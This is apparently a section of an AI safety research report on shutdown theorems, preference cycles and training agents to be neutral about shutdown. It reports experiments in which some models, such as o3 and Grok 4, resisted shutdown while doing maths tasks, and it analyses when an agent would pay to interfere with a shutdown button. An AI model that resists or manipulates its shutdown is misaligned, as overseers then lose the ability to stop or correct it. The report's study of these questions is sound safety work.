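A cyclic agent can escape the result if its rule treats shutdown differently from other outcomes. Suppose it compares the outcomes in sequence and always considers shutdown last. Both cycles then lead to shutdown, because the last option wins. This requires a cycle, since the order makes no difference to an agent with a transitive ranking. But the protection comes from the fixed order, and removing one of the other options can change the result, as it can under the similar rule for the agent that weighs survival against output.

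POST avoids the theorem in a different way, because its set of possible goals does not allow the swaps that the theorem needs. A developer can change what a POST-agent wants within each trajectory length, but swapping a short trajectory with a long one would usually create preferences between lengths, which POST forbids. Lacking such preferences does not by itself prevent an agent from usually staying on, though. An agent that chose at random among one short trajectory and nine long ones would stay on 90% of the time.

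Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can teach an agent many tasks. They illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A weak learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, whatever the reward. A better one can collect a key in that room or a sword elsewhere, so swapping the rewards for the two items can make the agent leave. Cycles in the resulting agents' preferences do not make such a training method less retargetable.

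### Are all goals equally likely?

The theorem counts goals, so using it to predict what real agents will do requires a further assumption about how likely each goal is. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats the swapped versions of a goal as equally likely, to represent complete ignorance of what an agent wants. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but that it may be of little use for prediction, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power. Tarsney's results assume expected utility maximisation, so they do not cover agents with cyclic preferences.

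Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the method of counting goals. The objection targets an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which the retargetability result generalises. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, we have an easy way to make agents harmless. We could reply that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much like being shut down, but then we would no longer be treating every assignment of values as equally plausible.

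The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If we count death by a red ghost and death by a blue ghost as separate outcomes, there are two ways to die and two ways to survive, and the average chance of survival falls from two-thirds to a half, even though only our description of the agent's options has changed.

Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on swapped versions of them. It is not merely luck that someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of swapped goals that favour a crime, but it hardly makes this person more likely to commit one.

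In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a situation unlike any the agent has encountered, many of these reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that agents generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if no albino snakes appeared in its training.

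These objections weaken the step from "most goals" to "most agents", especially when developers have trained an agent extensively on requests to stop. They are less convincing when training leaves an agent's goals badly wrong in unpredictable ways. The objections apply equally to transitive and cyclic agents. If they succeed, counting goals gives little reason to expect any agent to resist shutdown, and if they fail, a cycle alone does not exempt an agent from the tendency to resist.

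## What has been measured in AI systems

Language models sometimes make cyclic choices, but stronger models do so less often. Some models also resist shutdown, although clear instructions usually prevent this. Researchers have studied these two behaviours in separate experiments, so there is little evidence on whether cyclic choices change what a model does when someone is about to shut it down.

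### How researchers count cycles

Researchers usually show a model two options, make it pick one, and repeat this for many pairs. They then take three options at a time and check whether the model's choices form a cycle, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers in this way. Each model had to start work on the option it picked, so its choices had consequences. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers split 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and compared them only within groups, which gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples per model. In another experiment, the models chose between two tasks from real occupations, with 180 tasks forming 720 pairs and 1,680 triples.

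More capable models had fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Six other capability measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning that their chances of picking one option over another were further from 50%.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had already reported both trends in *Utility Engineering* (2025), after asking models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes were often remote from the models' work, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and nothing depended on the answers. Wang and colleagues found the same trends in choices that a model had to act on.

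Both trends count against relying on inconsistent preferences for safety. As models improve, they have fewer preference cycles that could keep the shutdown theorems from applying, and they act more reliably on the preferences they have.

### Position bias

Some of these cycles come from the order in which the options appear. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest order bias, favouring the first of two work tasks by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring any particular task but can create cycles.

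A model with a consistent ranking can still make cyclic choices if it favors whichever option comes first, as an example constructed for this report shows. Suppose a model values three questions, A, B and C, at 3, 2 and 1 points, adds 1.5 points to whichever comes first, and picks the higher total. It always picks A over C, because the bonus is smaller than the 2-point gap between them. But it picks B over A when B comes first, and C over B when C comes first. If positions are random, both happen together a quarter of the time, and the model then prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. A model that chose entirely at random would produce cycles at the same rate.

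The cycles disappear if researchers ask about each pair in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same. The model then prefers A to C but has no settled preference between A and B or between B and C. Luce's coffee drinker, who can taste only large differences in sugar, has the same pattern of preferences.

When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias on the questions, the correlation with capability weakened from −0.67 to −0.60. A rank correlation, which ignores how much models differ, weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, when they left out seven models, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

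Models that reason before answering also had much less position bias. On the questions, their average bias was equivalent to odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 for models that answer directly. Many of the most capable models reason first, so part of the fall in cycles may come from more careful reading of both options rather than more consistent preferences.

Wang and colleagues regard the full results as more representative, since a model's choices are incoherent whether position bias or something else produces the cycles. But the source matters for predicting behaviour around shutdown, because an agent at work usually has to generate its own options, and a bias towards the first option would then depend on which one it generated first. A large enough difference in value would also outweigh the bias, as it does between A and C, so position bias would least restrain an agent that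 strongly prefers to stay on.

### One inconsistent agent or several consistent rankings

Chawla and colleagues designed their experiment to separate real inconsistency from noise and position bias. Each of their four tasks had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. They showed the model every pair in both orders and four wordings, with the options labelled by random letters, and sampled several answers each time.

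After ruling out a single noisy ranking as the explanation, the researchers estimated how many consistent rankings a model would have to switch between to produce its choices. Rankings that the model rarely used counted for less. On the moral dilemmas about the runaway car, the estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Human answers to the same dilemmas required about 2.6. The most common human ranking, with 59% of the weight, tended to favor sparing children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to favor sparing doctors and executives.

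A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, two of its rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, placed Denver third, while its most common ranking placed Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, so the different rankings seem to reflect confusion about one fact.

Estimates close to five rankings are uncertain, because the statistical model allowed at most five and worked well on simulated data only with up to four. The mixture explanation also does not fit one result on the moral dilemmas. The estimate for Gemma 4 31B was a single ranking, yet its choices departed further from what one noisy ranking allows than those of GPT-OSS 20B, whose choices required almost four. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could also produce such patterns.

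A check based on the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used for human choices could rule out a mixture of consistent rankings. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if a model draws on a mixture of rankings in fixed proportions, the percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200. The votes of Condorcet's three committee members reach that limit, with two-thirds for each preference. If a model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total would be 240, and no such mixture could explain it. A mixture could still explain the choices if the proportions weren't fixed, because the comparison itself might influence which ranking the model uses.

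Under either explanation, the agent can still have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. A strict cycle makes the agent's behaviour depend on the situation, while a mixture of rankings can make it vary between runs even when the situation is the same.

An even mixture could also look safe in a test. Suppose half of a model's rankings put staying on above shutting down, and the other half put shutting down first. If neither option requires giving anything up, the model stays on half the time. The work on POST treats random choice as a lack of preference, so by that measure the model has no preference about shutdown. But it does have one on each run. If it could influence the button by giving up one fact, and its preference were strong enough, it would do so on every run, to prevent shutdown on half of them and to cause it on the others. An agent that had no preference and satisfied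 Thornley's condition against costly shifts would refuse. A test therefore has to make the model give something up to influence shutdown.

### Training on cyclic preferences

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model, which predicts human judgements by giving every answer a score. Scores are transitive, so a reward model of this kind cannot represent a cycle in what people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second part that can. For two answers y and y′, their model computes:

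s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′

Here r is an ordinary score, v and v′ are lists of numbers that represent the two answers, and W is a matrix chosen so that the last term changes sign when the answers are swapped. The first part ranks the answers, and the last term can represent cycles. Like SSB utility, the formula scores pairs of options instead of single ones.

The improvement was small. On a benchmark of how well reward models pick out good answers, the best version based on a small Gemma model was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative. With a larger Llama model, the figures were 71.0% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues also found signs that the cyclic part had learned some ordinary ranking information, so the improvement may not come entirely from representing cycles.

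They then used the reward model to train language models. They measured the quality of the answers, but not whether the trained models' own choices formed cycles. The training is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of answers that no other answer or mixture beats on average. This is the same idea as a maximal lottery.

Whether training on human preferences could give a model cyclic preferences probably depends on which choices the training includes. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly. If the model can always give any of the three, training leads it to give each a third of the time, which need not give it cyclic preferences. But if some prompts allow only A or B, others only B or C, and others only C or A, training rewards choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and a model that learned to do this would choose in a cycle.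 Agents often face such restricted choices, so training on agents' work could pass on cycles that training on open-ended conversation would not.

Huang and colleagues' schedule also limits the effect. In round t, they multiply the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third, the last round in their main experiments.

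An inherited cycle would matter for shutdown mainly if it included outcomes of different lengths. That could happen if people's judgements about when an agent should stop working formed a cycle.

### What models do when shutdown is coming

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether AI models resist shutdown. As Thorstad describes the experiments, thirteen models worked through maths problems and were told partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in about nine trials out of ten. An instruction to allow shutdown almost eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction explained that it applied even in the middle of a task. Grok 4 complied almost every time only when the instruction took priority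 over all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined why models resist in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if it went ahead with the shutdown immediately, so their figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's. They ran 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of instructions:

| What the instructions included | Immediate compliance |
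|---|---|
| Only the maths task | 7% |
| Advance notice that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| A statement that allowing shutdown took priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same priority, and a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because they had conflicting instructions, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

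Transitive preferences can explain these results. A model that gives priority to finishing its task has a reason to stay on until it finishes, and loses that reason when it has finished or when its instructions put shutdown first. Different rates under different wordings don't show intransitive preferences either, because the instructions are part of the situation and a model can have consistent preferences in each situation. To find a cycle, researchers would need to compare at least three options under the same instructions.

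One reader objected that the models may still have recognised that staying on would help them, but given more weight to the instructions. On this view, the experiment shows that instructions can override the incentive to stay on, but not that the incentive is absent. The disagreement matters most in situations that the instructions don't cover.

Full compliance in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, though in their set-up it worked better than Palisade's clarified instructions. The models also may not have treated the shutdown as real. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. These experiments used models from 2025, and the rates may differ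 for newer ones.

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Researchers testing POST try to change an agent's preferences rather than its instructions. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

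Their method, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), groups runs into a series and reduces the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The reward for a coin is:

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of possible lengths. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run nine times in a row, the multiplier is 0.62 for a tenth long run and 1.61 for a short run.

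The agent cannot tell which run of the series it is in, so it cannot alternate deliberately. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length at random with equal probability and collect as much as possible at the chosen length.

They measure the results in two ways. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choices between lengths:

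neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

When there are two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin at each length, and they didn't need much more training than the ordinary agents.

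A high neutrality score does not guarantee that an agent is indifferent about shutdown. An agent that chose the long run 70% of the time would still score 0.88. An agent with an even mixture of opposing rankings would score 1, even though it would sacrifice something on every run to influence shutdown.

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score does not reflect a loss of performance. An agent that presses the button half the time collects 2.5 on average, while one that always presses it collects 3. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, yet both agents would still have perfect usefulness. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding the total would teach agents to prefer longer runs. The drawback is that the agent gives no weight to the benefits of running longer. An agent with intransitive indifference between run lengths would make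 the same choices and have the same loss.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and to two language models, Qwen and Llama. A summary of the paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents: Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, reports that the reinforcement learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models scored close to the maximum.

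The researchers then gave the language models situations unlike those in training, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown occurred:

| Model | Average chance of paying, ordinary training | Average chance of paying, DReST | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, ordinary training | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 1% |
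| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

This is a more informative test than neutrality alone, because a model with an even mixture of opposing rankings would tend to pay. The training clearly reduced these payments, but Qwen still paid 30% of the time, whereas an agent that satisfied Thornley's Neutrality principle would never pay. Across ten independent choices of this kind, Qwen would have a 97% chance of paying at least once.

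A developer could reduce the payments much further by making the model always take its most likely option. Qwen would then pay on only 1% of the prompts. But it would also stop choosing at random between lengths, and the training uses random choice to produce a lack of preference. The sampling method can therefore matter as much as the training.

### An experiment that would test transitivity and shutdown together

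None of these studies tests whether a model's choices about its own shutdown are transitive. Wang and colleagues mention a related experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in which a model plays a game for points and receives a penalty, such as shutdown, if it earns the maximum. The experiment can show how a model trades points against shutdown, but a test of transitivity would also need comparisons among several outcomes, including shutdown at different times.

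This report proposes an original experiment in which researchers would give a model a real research task in a closed environment and let it choose between pairs of the fact-finder's twelve trajectories. Six are short and six are long, and each set ranges from 0 to 5 facts. The model's choice would determine how long it runs and what it can discover. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders, with four wordings and ten repetitions, would give 80 choices per pair and 5,280 overall. If the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the three percentages would add up to 240, more than five standard errors above 200, the limit for a mixture of rankings.

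The researchers can also check whether a model keeps the same ranking throughout a run. A language model carries over only its fixed weights and the text in its context from one step to the next, including any reasoning it has written. The researchers can therefore copy a run partway through and give each copy a different comparison. If the text already determines which ranking the model uses, the copies' choices will fit a single ranking, even if choices from separate runs do not.

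In the last stage, the model can influence a shutdown button. The researchers offer Prevent, Leave and Cause in pairs and then all together, vary the chances of a press, and sometimes charge a small price for interfering. They also offer a choice between Prevent and a gamble with the same odds but no interference, to look for an aversion that appears in only some comparisons. The results would help to distinguish four kinds of agent:

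| Agent | Free choices between staying on and shutting down | Choices by copies of one run | When interfering has a small price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with occasional mistakes | Mostly follow the ranking | Mostly agree | Pays for the outcome it prefers |
| Several rankings, one for each run | Vary between runs | Mostly agree | Pays, but for different outcomes on different runs |
| Strict cycle across lengths | Depend on the pair | Still form a cycle | Pays, but for different outcomes with different pairs |
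| No preference between lengths | Random | Random | Refuses, if it satisfies Neutrality |

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test, as Gemini's reasoning suggests. Its answer to a direct question about shutdown may also differ from what it would do if nobody mentioned the button. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the last stage during ordinary work, without presenting the three actions as a list. Running the whole experiment before and after DReST training would show whether the training removes a model's preferences about shutdown or only makes its free choices look random.
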